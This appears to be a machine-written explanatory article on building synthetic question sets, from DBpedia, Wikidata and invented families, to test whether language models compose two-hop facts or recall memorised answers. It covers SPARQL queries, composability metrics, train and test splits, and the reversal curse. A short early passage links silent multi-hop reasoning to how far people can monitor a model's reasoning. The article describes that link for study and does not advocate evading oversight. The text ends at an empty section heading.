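# Synthetic Question Sets for Telling Memorised Answers from Composed Ones in Language Models

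## What the questions are meant to tell apart

A language model is a computer program, trained on a very large collection of writing, that continues a text one small piece at a time. If the text is a question, the continuation is usually an answer, and often a correct one. The model may have memorised a correct answer from its training text, or composed it from facts that appeared there only separately. To tell these cases apart, researchers write programs that generate questions in bulk, either from a knowledge base (a database of facts about named things, such as DBpedia) or from facts about invented people. They then compare a model's answers to questions that need one fact with its answers to questions that need several.

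The difference between memorised and composed answers affects what a test score means, because a model that has stored many answers can score well and still fail to combine two facts that nobody has written down together. It also matters for supervising AI systems, since people can check a model's reasoning only if the model writes it out. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) chose two-fact questions in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* because a model that could not combine even two facts silently would probably have to write out the longer reasoning needed to cause serious harm.

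### A small family

In an invented family, Dana's parent is Ines, and Ines's parent is Vera. Ines has another child, Milo. The example lists only one parent per person, so every question below has a single right answer.

A knowledge base would hold this family as triples, each of them one fact in the form subject, relation, object:

- (Dana, parent, Ines)
- (Ines, parent, Vera)
- (Milo, parent, Ines)

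"Who is Dana's parent?" is a one-hop question, because a single triple answers it. "Who is Dana's grandparent?" is a two-hop question, because no triple in the list joins Dana to the answer, Vera, and finding it requires two triples that both include Ines. Dana, who is named in the question, is the head entity, and Ines, who is not, is the bridge entity. "Who is Dana's sibling?" also requires going through Ines, but the answer is Milo.

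Research papers express the same thing in symbols. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) chains (e1, r1, e2) and (e2, r2, e3) into a two-hop fact (e1, r1, r2, e3), which omits the bridge entity e2. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) uses functions instead. If f takes Dana to Ines and g takes Ines to Vera, then Dana's grandparent is g(f(Dana)), which is Vera. Most of the difficulty in this field arises because the answer "Vera" doesn't show whether the model computed f(Dana) along the way.

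A question that appears to require two hops can also be closer to one. The LessWrong post *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* gives the example of asking for the day of the month on which the 17th US president was born. The bridge entity is nominally Andrew Johnson, but writers introduce him by that number so often that "17th US president" is nearly a second name for him, which leaves the model little to look up in the first hop.

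### Three ways to arrive at Vera

Suppose a model answers the grandparent question with "Vera". It may have memorised the connection from a training document that contained the words "Dana, granddaughter of Vera". In that case, it didn't use the two parent triples to answer, and it might not be able to say who Ines is.

The model may instead have taken a shortcut, which here means reaching the answer without going through Ines and without having stored a statement of it. For example, the names Dana and Vera may co-occur (appear in the same training documents) in an account of a wedding that never gives their relationship. A model that strongly associates the names could then answer "Vera" to the grandparent question, and quite possibly to "Who is Dana's aunt?" as well. Guessing is another shortcut. If the question asks for the country where Dana's parent was born, Dana's own country is a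 likely answer. Guessing works best when there are few possible answers, so the LessWrong post's question templates allow enough different answers that always giving the most common one should score under 5%.

Or the model composed the answer: it retrieved Ines as Dana's parent, retrieved Vera as Ines's parent, and joined the two.

All three routes end in the same word, so a correct answer alone is no evidence for one over another. Counting many correct answers does not help either if the routes are mixed in unknown proportions. Researchers met a version of this problem before large language models were common, in reading tests that supplied paragraphs with each question. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (2019) reports that a model limited to one paragraph at a time still reached an F1 score (a measure of overlap with the right answer) of 53 out of 100, even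 with 500 decoy paragraphs. The questions had been built from two facts, but the model did not always need both to answer them.

There is direct evidence that current models reach correct answers in more than one way. Khandelwal and Pavlick examined Llama 3 (3B), a small model from Meta, on two-hop tasks that it got right. The model processes its input through a stack of layers, and a technique called the logit lens translates the internal state at each layer into the words it most resembles. When the model had to find a word's antonym and translate it into Spanish, the English antonym appeared in earlier layers than the Spanish word. But no trace of the director appeared when it went from a film to its director's birth year, although the year was correct. Across tasks, accuracy correlated only weakly with the presence of such a trace (r² = 0.22). The logit lens shows only part of a model's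 internal state, so a missing trace does not prove that the model skipped the step. Still, the contrast between the two tasks is hard to explain if the model reaches every correct answer in the same way.

A model can even reach a single answer by two routes at once. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It found internal features (patterns of activity that a person can label) for Texas as an intermediate step between Dallas and Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and switched on those for California, the output changed to "Sacramento". A stored link directly from Dallas to Austin would not respond to that swap, so the result is good evidence of composition. But the same analysis also found shortcut reasoning alongside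 the two-step path. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), simplifies the finding by leaving out the shortcut and describing the model as combining facts "rather than regurgitating a memorized response".

This kind of inspection is slow and often fails. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Synthetic question sets are instead designed to make stored answers and shortcuts unavailable, or at least unlikely, so that composition is the best remaining explanation of a right answer.

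### Where the facts are, and what the model may write

One place a model can get its facts is its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It picks up most of its facts during pretraining, the long first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection. Fine-tuning is a shorter, later stage on a smaller, chosen set of texts, often questions with their answers. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) pretrained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, fine-tuned them on questions about half of those people, and tested them on questions about the other half.

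The same work distinguishes storing a sentence from being able to use it. A model may complete "Abraham Lincoln was born in" correctly and still fail when someone asks which city Lincoln was born in. Researchers therefore do not count a fact as known merely because it was in the training text. Here, a model knows (Dana, parent, Ines) if it answers the one-hop question correctly.

The other place is the prompt, the text given to the model. A tester can write "Dana's parent is Ines. Ines's parent is Vera." and put the grandparent question underneath. If the prompt contains only the question, the test is closed-book. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* (2020) gave that name to answering from stored knowledge without supporting text. Supplying the text can help a lot even when the model has already read it. *NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) tested small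 models whose whole pretraining collection is public, on questions whose answers had been located in that collection. One model with 1.9 billion weights answered 20% of a set of search-engine questions correctly closed-book, and 47% when the prompt included a passage from its pretraining text that contained the answer. A model that fails a closed-book question may therefore have failed only to recall the facts. Putting the facts in the prompt removes most of the need for recall, so the model mainly has to combine them.

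Testers also decide what the model may write before it answers. With a chain of thought, the model writes out intermediate steps, such as "Dana's parent is Ines, Ines's parent is Vera, so the answer is Vera." In latent answering, it must give the name immediately. Balesni and colleagues asked the same two-hop question both ways, telling the model either to go step by step or to answer directly with no other text. Once the model has written down the bridge entity, Ines, it only has to answer a one-hop question about her. When it answers directly, any work on Ines has to happen inside the model's layers, where a reader cannot see it.

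Latent answering is the harder and more disputed case, and most of the tests described here use it. It would matter even for models that normally write out their steps. A later instalment (2026) of *Physics of Language Models*, the series Allen-Zhu and Li began, points out that a model able to take two hops per written step could, in principle, reason twice as deep in a chain of thought of the same length. Silent computation also has a limit, which Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) call opaque serial depth in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They define it as the longest computation a model can carry out without interpretable intermediate steps, and calculate upper bounds on it for Google's Gemma 3 models. These bounds limit what a model could do, but experiments are needed to show how much it actually does, and two hops are the smallest case.

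### Counting

A model that has never learned who Dana's parent is will fail the grandparent question, and the failure reveals nothing about its ability to combine facts. The standard measure therefore leaves such questions out. Latent composability is a fraction:

latent composability = (two-hop questions answered correctly and latently, with both single facts known) ÷ (all two-hop questions with both single facts known)

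The compositionality gap is the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong, out of those for which it correctly answers a separate question about each of the two facts.

Suppose a tester asks a model 200 two-hop questions, along with the one-hop questions that make up each of them. For 120 of the 200, the model answers both one-hop questions correctly. Of those 120 two-hop questions, it answers 30 correctly when it has to answer immediately. Its latent composability is 30/120, or 25%, and its compositionality gap is 90/120, or 75%.

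Dividing by all 200 gives 15%, which mixes two kinds of failure. If we ignore any lucky answers among the other 80 questions, the model fails 170 times, 80 of them with at least one fact missing and 90 with both facts present. Suppose a second model has both facts for only 40 of the questions and answers 30 of those. Its score over all 200 is also 15%, but its composability is 75%. The overall score is therefore the same whether a model needs help combining facts, like the first, or needs more facts, like the second.

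In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) found that three models straight from pretraining gave stable answers to fewer than 15% of the single facts tested. That left fewer than five usable questions at each chain length, so the results showed almost nothing about whether these models could combine facts. Two fine-tuned models, Qwen3-8B and DeepHermes-3, each knew about 88% of the single facts. On questions that combined two facts, Qwen3-8B failed none of the 17 that qualified, while DeepHermes-3 failed 9 of 19. A test of single facts would miss this difference, though the samples are tiny and the questions asked for the order of two dated events instead of a chain through a bridge entity.

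Researchers define "compositionality gap" differently. Yu and colleagues describe it as the drop from single-hop to multi-hop accuracy. Khandelwal and Pavlick describe it as "the proportion of examples" with both hops right and the composition wrong, which in the case above might mean 90 out of 200, or 45%. The relative gap they plot uses the narrower denominator and would come to 75%. On that measure, over four tasks, the gap fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% for the largest. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) avoids the term and measures the fraction of two-hop answers that are right when both one-hop answers are, which is latent composability as defined here.

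Even the right denominator may include questions that don't belong in it, because one correct reply to "Who is Dana's parent?" could be luck. Yu and colleagues also require the model to answer consistently when they reword the question. This removed between 15% and 44% of the cases that a single check would have let through, which would be about 18 to 53 questions out of 120. They warn that some of the failures they count come from garbled formatting or distraction, so 90 wrong answers may include some that aren't failures to compose.

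The 30 successes are also open to doubt, because the formula counts right answers however the model reached them. The 80 questions left out of the fraction can help estimate how many of those successes were not composed. Suppose the model gets 10 of the 80 right. It can hardly have composed those answers, since it lacks at least one of the facts, so stored answers and shortcuts produce right answers about one time in eight. At the same rate among the 120, they would account for 15 of the 30 successes. The true number could well be higher, because people whose parents a model can name are likely to have more written about them, including about their grandparents.

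## Generating questions from DBpedia and what the generator controls

DBpedia is a free knowledge base that software builds from Wikipedia, mainly from infoboxes, the panels of basic facts with short labels beside the opening of many articles. If Dana had an article, its infobox might include a line labelled "parents" with a link to the article about Ines. The software would turn that line into the triple (Dana, parent, Ines).

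Infobox labels vary between types of article and between language editions of Wikipedia, so volunteers write rules on a public site, the Mappings Wiki, that connect each label to a relation in a common vocabulary. DBpedia calls this vocabulary its ontology and publishes a new version with each data release. The parent relation is dbo:parent, and people and things get names based on their article titles, such as dbr:Malia_Obama. A parent usually becomes an entity in DBpedia only if the infobox links to an article about them, so all three people in a grandparent question tend to have their own articles.

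The ontology also lists the type of thing that belongs on each side of a relation, and these entries need checking. For dbo:mother, it lists the subject's type as woman, but the subject of such a triple is the child. Software that draws inferences from the ontology would conclude that everybody with a recorded mother is female. For family questions, dbo:parent is a safer choice. *CompoST* (Schmidt, Schubert and Cimiano, 2025) uses dbo:parent and dbo:child in questions about the Obama family.

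Most recent question sets instead use Wikidata, a sister project of Wikipedia in which volunteers and automated tools enter triples directly. Wikidata had about 103 million entities and 11,000 relations when *Automatic Question-Answer Generation for Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kumar, Kim and colleagues, 2023) generated questions from it. It identifies entities and relations by number (Skype is Q40984 and the relation "developer" is P178). It also records fathers and mothers separately.

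The two bases also divide up facts differently. Han, Castro Ferreira and Gardent (2022), in *Generating Questions from Wikidata Triples*, tried to convert 3,625 DBpedia triples to Wikidata and could not convert 412 of them, because the relation had no counterpart or had several. The conversion also lost some distinctions, such as that between "ingredient" and "main ingredient" in DBpedia, which both became "has part" in Wikidata. A tester therefore can't simply rerun a question set from one base on the other. Both bases change constantly, so a careful tester works from a dated copy. Schmidt and colleagues used DBpedia as it stood in December 2022.

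### From triples to questions

Generation starts with choosing relations, because many of them make poor questions. Kumar and colleagues went through Wikidata's relations by hand and removed those like "part of", which lead to questions too vague to answer, and "family name", which puts the answer in the question ("What is the family name of Barack Obama?"). Relations also differ in how easy their answers are to guess. "Driving side" allows only left and right, whereas "child" has roughly 800,000 possible answers in Wikidata.

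That difference could skew a comparison between well-documented and obscure entities if one group had more questions about the easy relations. Kumar and colleagues gave both groups the same number of questions for each relation. With that control, GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, correctly answered 26.5% of questions about entities with 15 to 100 triples and 22.1% of those about entities with fewer than three.

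The program then looks up matching facts with a query in SPARQL, the standard language for searching triples. Names that begin with a question mark are blanks, and the database returns every way of filling them. This query finds people and their parents:

```
SELECT ?person ?parent WHERE {
  ?person dbo:parent ?parent .
}
```

A grandparent query needs two triples. They share the blank ?parent, which is the bridge entity:

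```
SELECT ?person ?parent ?grandparent WHERE {
  ?person dbo:parent ?parent .
  ?parent dbo:parent ?grandparent .
}
```

In a sibling query, both triples lead to the same parent:

```
SELECT DISTINCT ?person ?parent ?sibling WHERE {
  ?person dbo:parent ?parent .
  ?sibling dbo:parent ?parent .
  FILTER (?sibling != ?person)
}
```

Without the FILTER line, Dana would appear as her own sibling, since she also has Ines as a parent. These queries work unchanged on DBpedia's public query service, which has the dbo: prefix built in. To look up one person, the tester replaces ?person with that person's identifier. Keeping ?parent in the output is useful because the program also has to write the one-hop questions that check whether the model knows each fact.

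DBpedia sometimes records a family fact in only one direction. For instance, the infobox for Ines may list Dana as a child while Dana's infobox lists no parents. Replacing dbo:parent with (dbo:parent|^dbo:child), where the caret reverses the child relation, matches facts recorded in either direction.

Next, the program turns the triples into English. The simplest method is a template, a sentence with gaps for names. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gives two templates for family relations. For Dana, they would produce "Who is the grandmother of Dana?" and "Who is Dana's grandmother?" A lexicon, which lists the words and grammar that go with each relation, is more flexible because a program can combine them into longer phrases such as "the spouse of the child of". Schmidt and colleagues used 1,070 handmade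 entries covering 147 DBpedia relations.

A language model can also write the questions. Kumar and colleagues showed GPT-3 two triples with matching questions and then a new triple. The wording improved when the prompt included the answer. Given only the name David Peel Yates and the relation "conflict", GPT-3 wrote "What conflict was David Peel Yates involved in?" When it also had the answer, World War II, it used "serve in" instead of "involved in". But a language model can make mistakes that a template would not. The researchers checked 100 questions that GPT-3 had answered wrongly and found that 12 did not match their source triples.

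Han and colleagues trained a smaller model, BART, to write questions and let the user choose the question word. The same triple about Henri Poincaré can produce "Where was Henri Poincaré born?" or a question that begins "Which country". The choice affects scoring as well as style, because "where" leaves open whether the answer should be a town or a country.

The program's list of acceptable answers can leave out reasonable ones. Asked where the pop group Lovelyz was formed, a model might answer "South Korea" and be marked wrong because the triple lists "Seoul". It might also write "WWII" for "World War II". Wikidata supplies aliases for many names, but not every possible spelling. Kumar and colleagues examined 100 wrong answers and found that 45 were plainly wrong, 19 were too general or too specific, 9 were correct but in the wrong form, and 3 were correct alternatives to the listed answer.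 If the sample is typical, accepting the last three groups would raise GPT-3's accuracy on the most obscure entities from 22% to about 46%. A strict marker would still reject some of the overly general answers, but the scoring rule affects the result more than the obscurity of the entities does.

Finally, the program removes ambiguous questions. "Who was cast in Jesus?" could refer to a film from 1979 or another from 1999, so a generator has to add a detail or drop the question. Generators commonly also keep only questions with a single recorded answer. This causes errors with grandparents, because everyone has several. If DBpedia lists only one, the record is incomplete, and a model that correctly names a different grandparent is marked wrong. It is better to accept every recorded grandparent, or to ask for the maternal grandmother, since there is normally only one.

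### Deciding what goes into training and what into the test

Many experiments train a model on some of the generated questions and test it on others. The program can record the triples and template behind each question, so the tester can choose exactly what to hold back from training.

The tester can leave some people out of the training questions, for example by training the model on grandparent questions about other families and then asking it about Dana. This prevents the model from repeating an answer it saw during that training only if the tester leaves out Dana's whole family. Dana and Milo have the same grandparent, so training on Milo's question would reveal the answer to Dana's.

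Holding back some templates from training checks whether the model relies on particular wording. If every training question begins "Who is the grandparent of", the model may learn to respond to that phrase alone, so the test should use different wording, such as "Who is the mother or father of Dana's parent?"

A split by composition trains the model on individual facts and tests it on combinations it hasn't seen. For example, the model trains on "Who is Dana's parent?" and "Who is Ines's parent?", and the grandparent question appears only in the test. Of the splits, this one most directly tests whether a model can compose facts. But if the test also has new people and new wording, a failure could come from either of those or from the new combinations.

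Shared templates were a problem in earlier work on DBpedia. DBNQA, released in 2018, has 894,499 questions, each with a SPARQL query that answers it. Its makers took questions from two smaller sets, replaced the names with gaps, and filled the gaps with other DBpedia entries. For example, "Is Peter Piper Pizza in the pizza industry?" became "Is tiger aircraft in the aerospace industry?" Other researchers trained models to translate the questions into queries, but they split the set at random, so the same templates appeared in both the training and test data.

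Linjordet and Balog (2020), in *Sanitizing Synthetic Training Data Generation for Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs*, measured how much this helped the models. They used BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely the wording of a model's query matches the correct one. Under a random split, their best model scored 80.5. When they held back whole templates and trained the same type of model again, it scored 84.7 on new questions from familiar templates but 54.6 on questions from unfamiliar ones. The two stronger models did improve on unfamiliar templates as they got more training data, so some of what they had learned carried over.

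The exact size of that drop is uncertain. DBNQA does not record which template produced each question, so Linjordet and Balog had to infer the template by matching the text. They also used small recurrent networks, an older design than today's language models. But the flaw in the random split doesn't depend on the type of model, and it can affect any question set that a program generates from templates.

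Schmidt and colleagues built CompoST around a split by composition. They began with branching patterns of up to nine triples, found real examples of each pattern in DBpedia, and wrote a question for the whole pattern and for every connected part of it. Two of the shorter questions are "Who is the spouse of the child of Marian Shields Robinson?" and "Who is the spouse of Michelle Obama and parent of Malia Obama?" A longer question combines them by asking who is married to Robinson's child and is a parent of Malia Obama.

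CompoST has three versions, each with 2,803 questions. In the easy version, the training questions cover up to 75% of a pattern's triples. The limit falls to 50% in the medium version and 25% in the hard one, though training always includes some questions with two triples, to show how triples can join. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, did best after fine-tuning on the training questions. The F1 score here compares the results of the model's query with those of the correct query, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.45 on the easy test, 0.26 on the medium test and 0.09 on the hard test, compared with at least 0.92 on the training questions.

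The models might have failed because they could not recall the parts, so Schmidt and colleagues put up to ten solved questions in the prompt, which together contained everything needed for the new one. The best score on the hard test rose to 0.51, and no model scored above 0.57 on any version. They also calculated a stricter score, which resembles latent composability. It counts a correct answer as a success only if the model also correctly answers every smaller question contained in the original question. It counts a wrong answer as a failure to compose only if the model has correctly answered a set of smaller questions that covers the whole. Without the solved questions in the prompt, the best result on this measure was 0.31.

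All of these scores measure how well a model translates questions into SPARQL queries, not how well it recalls facts. DBpedia supplies the answer when the query runs. A model could write a correct query for Malia Obama's parents without having stored who they are, and a model that has stored many facts about the family could still fail by using the wrong name for a relation. CompoST therefore gives no direct evidence about whether models can combine facts stored in their weights without writing out intermediate steps.

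Even as a test of translation, it mixes new patterns with greater length, because the researchers put the largest of the held-back patterns in the test. After training on the hard version, GPT-4o-mini did fairly well on patterns with an extra branch but scored 0.01 on the full pattern of nine triples. Some of the drop may be due to length alone. The models all date from 2024, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

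### Family questions from logical rules

Ho and colleagues' 2WikiMultiHopQA tests family facts but supplies them in paragraphs from Wikipedia. Most of its 192,606 questions compare things or spell out both steps, as in "Who is the founder of the company that distributed La La Land film?", but 7,478 express two steps as one relation, such as "grandchild".

These questions come from logical rules over Wikidata. If a's father is b and b's father is c, for example, then c is a's paternal grandfather. The researchers began with the output of AMIE, a program that searches knowledge bases for such regularities, and checked the rules by hand. They kept 28, of which 24 concern families. These are some of them:

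| First relation | Second relation | Implied relation |
|---|---|---|
| father | father | paternal grandfather |
| mother | mother | maternal grandmother |
| child | child | grandchild |
| father | child | sibling |
| mother | sibling | uncle or aunt |
| spouse | mother | mother-in-law |
| sibling | mother | mother |
| child | mother | wife |

The last two often hold but not always, since half-siblings can have different mothers and a child's parents may never have married. Where a rule had exceptions, Ho and colleagues checked its conclusion against Wikidata before using it.

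Their program also checks that the summary of the head entity's article mentions the bridge entity but not the answer, and that the bridge entity's summary mentions the answer. This makes it harder to find the answer in one paragraph, but it also excluded some otherwise sensible rules. For example, a person's birthplace and the country it is in often imply their nationality, but articles about people tend to give the nationality straight away.

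To make sure that each question had one answer, the researchers used only relations with a single recorded value. This works for questions about paternal grandfathers. Sibling questions go from a person to their father and then to the father's child, so if the researchers applied this restriction to both steps, they kept only fathers with one recorded child. That child should be the person in the question. A sibling question can therefore survive only if a gap in Wikidata leaves that person off the father's list of children, even though their own entry links to him.

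Even with these checks, many questions had shortcuts. Ho and colleagues trained a single-hop model, which reads one paragraph at a time, on part of the set and tested it on the rest, rotating which part was held out. It solved 154,878 questions, or about 80%. They put all of these in the training data and drew the test questions from the remainder.

### Errors in the base

A generator copies its knowledge base's mistakes and gaps into the answer key. For family questions, missing parents cause the most trouble. Suppose DBpedia lists Ines as Dana's parent and Vera as Ines's parent, but has no entry for Dana's father, Karl, whose mother is Rosa. A model correctly answers the two one-hop questions with "Ines" and "Vera". Asked for Dana's grandparent, it answers "Rosa", which is also correct, but the scoring program marks it wrong and records a failure to combine two known facts. The one-hop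 questions don't reveal the scoring error, because the model passed them.

The one-hop questions are more useful against wrong links, as when an infobox points to a different person with the same name as Dana's mother. If 5% of triples are wrong and the errors are independent, nearly 10% of two-hop questions will contain at least one wrong triple. But a model that knows Dana's real mother will be marked wrong on the one-hop question, so the faulty two-hop question will be excluded from the calculation of latent composability, though it would still lower a simple accuracy score.

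Half-siblings need a decision from the tester. The sibling query above returns anyone who shares at least one parent with the person. To find full siblings, the query has to match two parents:

```
SELECT DISTINCT ?person ?sibling WHERE {
  ?person dbo:parent ?p1, ?p2 .
  ?sibling dbo:parent ?p1, ?p2 .
  FILTER (?p1 != ?p2 && ?sibling != ?person)
}
```

This version misses every pair of full siblings for whom DBpedia doesn't list both parents. It would not find Dana and Milo, because DBpedia lists only one of their parents, Ines. A tester who can accept half-siblings will get more questions from the looser query, as long as the scoring program accepts every sibling the query returns.

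When a question set pairs triples with text, the text may not match the triple. The program behind 2WikiMultiHopQA treats the first sentence that mentions the answer as the one that states the relation. For the triple (Rakel Dink, spouse, Hrant Dink), it selected a sentence that describes her as head of the Hrant Dink Foundation but doesn't mention a marriage. Ho and colleagues filtered out many such cases, then checked 100 of the remaining examples by hand and found mismatches in eight. Questions with such mismatches can't be answered reliably from the text alone.

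### What the model has already read

A tester who generates the questions still has no control over pretraining, and what a model learned during pretraining can affect its results even when the test supplies all the necessary information. In *SPARQL Query Generation with LLMs*, Gashkov, Perevalov and colleagues (2025) asked 11 openly available models to translate questions into queries for Wikidata. Given only the question, the models almost always failed. The best, Mistral-Large, got 6% right on QALD-9-plus, a version of a widely used question set, and 61% when the prompt also gave the correct identifiers, such as Q40984 for Skype.

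The researchers then replaced the identifiers with made-up ones, such as kg:6211, and removed any mention of Wikidata. Mistral-Large's score fell to 46%. More tellingly, several models wrote real Wikidata identifiers that were not in the prompt and very likely came from the training data.

The fall in the score is weaker evidence of memorisation. Wikidata's identifiers begin with Q for an entity and P for a relation, while the made-up ones all looked alike, which may have made the queries harder to write. Gashkov and colleagues also attribute the models' poor results on MCWQ, a rarely used question set, to a lack of memorised material. Mistral-Large scored only 8% on it, even with the real identifiers. But many MCWQ questions combine several conditions, which may also explain the poor results. The researchers tried rewriting the questions in better English, which made little difference, but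 the rewritten questions kept those conditions.

Those models had memorised codes for things, but a model asked about real families may have memorised the answer itself, because DBpedia's facts come from Wikipedia, which developers commonly include in pretraining. Even if a query shows that no triple in DBpedia joins Dana to Vera, an article, obituary or family-history page may still call Dana Vera's granddaughter. Schmidt and colleagues point out that even where a model's pretraining text is public, it is too large for anyone to check reliably for more than exact matches. A tester can avoid this problem by inventing the people. With real people, the tester can only keep Dana's grandparent out of later training.

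## How grandparent and sibling questions differ from recalling one fact

Unlike a one-hop question, a grandparent or sibling question needs a rule for joining two triples. If parent(x, y) means that x's parent is y, the rules are:

```
parent(x, y) and parent(y, z)            →  grandparent(x, z)
parent(x, y) and parent(z, y) and x ≠ z  →  sibling(x, z)
```

The grandparent question uses the same lookup twice, from child to parent. The sibling question also starts with that lookup, from Dana to Ines, but then has to go from parent to child, from Ines to Milo. Milo's triple runs from him to Ines, so the second step uses it backwards. The condition x ≠ z is equivalent to the FILTER line in the sibling query.

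A database can search triples from either end, so neither the grandparent question nor the sibling question is harder for it. For a language model, the order of the names in the training sentences matters. Suppose the only training sentence about Milo is "Milo's parent is Ines". This teaches the model to produce "Ines" after "Milo", but a sibling question whose answer is Milo requires it to produce "Milo" after "Ines". If the training text also includes "Ines's children are Dana and Milo", the model can learn the step from Ines to Milo directly.

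"Ines is the parent of Milo" expresses the same triple with the names in the opposite order. A model that learned the whole family from sentences like this would easily recall Milo when given Ines, but both steps of the grandparent question would reverse the order in its training text. If every training sentence has the same form, a sibling question always involves one reversal, while a grandparent question involves either none or two. A tester comparing the two kinds of question therefore needs to know which sentence forms the model trained on.

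Notation for family relations can be misleading because some researchers put the parent first and others put the child first. *Large Language Models are In-Context Semantic Reasoners rather than Symbolic Reasoners* (Tang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) uses artificial family trees in which 28 relations follow from parenthood and gender. It writes "Alice is Bob's mother" as motherOf(Alice, Bob), with the parent first, whereas DBpedia's parent relation puts the child first.

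### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) gave this name to a model's failure to recall a fact in the opposite order from its training text. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Thirty facts always had the name first, and another 30 always had the description first. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases.

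For the facts with the description first, the largest GPT-3 model supplied the right name 96.7% of the time when given the description, but the right description 0.1% of the time when given the name. For the facts with the name first, it scored 50% in the trained order and 0% in reverse. In reverse, it didn't give the correct name a higher probability than a random one, so there was no sign of partial learning.

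The usual explanation is that training on "A is B" rewards the model for predicting B given A. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that the reverse question requires predicting A from B, which training on that sentence does not directly reinforce.

Berglund and colleagues also tested real families. They asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities. It named them 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of child and parent. When asked for each parent's child, it succeeded on 33% of those pairs, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as a success. GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Since GPT-4 had named the parent in all of these pairs, the 33% should be compared with 100%, not 79%.

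This second test is weaker evidence about the cause. Berglund and colleagues didn't know how often the parent came first in GPT-4's training text. GPT-4 might also have been tuned to withhold information about private people, so they repeated the test on Llama 1 models, which had no such tuning. These models were also much better at naming parents than children. But a parent known only for having a famous child is obscure, which could make questions that start from the parent harder whatever the word order, a problem that the invented celebrities avoid.

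Models can handle facts in the prompt differently from facts learned in training. Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could reverse a statement it had just read. Much weaker models may not be able to do this. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) reports that GPT-2, an early small model, favoured the wrong name in a father-and-son test.

Later work supports the word-order explanation. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, trained small models from scratch on invented people. Given B, the models had as much trouble recalling A from "A is a friend of B" as from "A is the father of B". Since "friend" means the same in both directions, this suggests that the failure doesn't come from misunderstanding how "father" and "son" are related. The gap between the two directions almost disappeared for people's jobs, which the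 training text stated in both orders.

Researchers have also reduced the reversal curse by changing how models train. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which has a different training objective from Llama, scored about 80% on one reversal task, while Llama scored 0%.

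These remedies may not teach a model to reverse facts in general. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) studied training a model to fill in hidden parts of a sentence. Reversal worked only if training sometimes hid the name that the reverse question would ask for. When it never did, accuracy fell to 0% on all three question sets where they tried this. The model's internal states for a fact and its reverse also stayed far apart, as if it had stored two separate facts. Their analysis could have missed a more complicated link between the two. But if they are right, a model that can go from Ines to Milo has probably learned to do so separately from going from Milo to Ines.

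The gap is also much smaller in some newer models. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first checked whether a model had stored each fact by giving it the original passage up to the answer. Among stored facts, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% when the question followed the order of the passage and 74% when the question reversed that order. With reasoning switched on, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2. In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, so the models could often recognise an answer they couldn't produce.

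That doesn't show that GPT-5 can reverse a fact it has read in only one order, because it may have read many of these facts in the other order on other pages. The percentages also aren't comparable with GPT-4's 33%, because the questions were about all kinds of subjects and the researchers had removed those with more than one answer.

For sibling questions, the one-hop check has to follow the direction of the step, so the check for getting from Ines to Milo is "Who are Ines's children?" A model may correctly answer the reverse question, "Who is Milo's parent?", but fail to get from Ines to Milo, and so appear unable to combine two facts it knows. If a model can name the children of only a third of parents, it can compose the answers to at most about a third of sibling questions, however good it is at combining facts.

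### What the kinship word adds

"Who is the parent of Dana's parent?" spells out both steps. "Who is Dana's grandparent?" has the same answer, but answering it also requires the rule that a grandparent is a parent's parent. Any large current model has already learned this rule, but a small model trained from scratch has to learn it from examples. Zhu and colleagues gave their models two linked "father" facts about new people and had them complete a sentence about the grandfather. Accuracy was near 0% after training on 50,000 invented families. After 100,000, it was 47.6%, compared with about 95% for simpler rules such as turning "father" into "son".

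Replacing familiar words has the opposite drawback. Tang and colleagues found that models from 2023 reasoned worse when symbols such as "r1" replaced relations like "parent", even when the prompt included the rules. A low score on such a test may therefore reflect the unfamiliar symbols as well as difficulty combining facts.

A kinship word such as "grandparent" also makes it more likely that the model has memorised the answer. Biographies often contain phrases like "granddaughter of Vera", but hardly anyone writes "Vera is Dana's parent's parent". If a model answers the "grandparent" question but not the spelled-out one, it may have memorised the relationship, although the awkward wording could also have confused it. To check whether the wording is the problem, the tester can describe an invented family in the prompt and ask both questions about it. A model that answers both correctly knows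 the word and can handle the wording.

For siblings, the spelled-out question is "Who is another child of Dana's parent?", where "another" rules out Dana herself.

### Scoring answers about families

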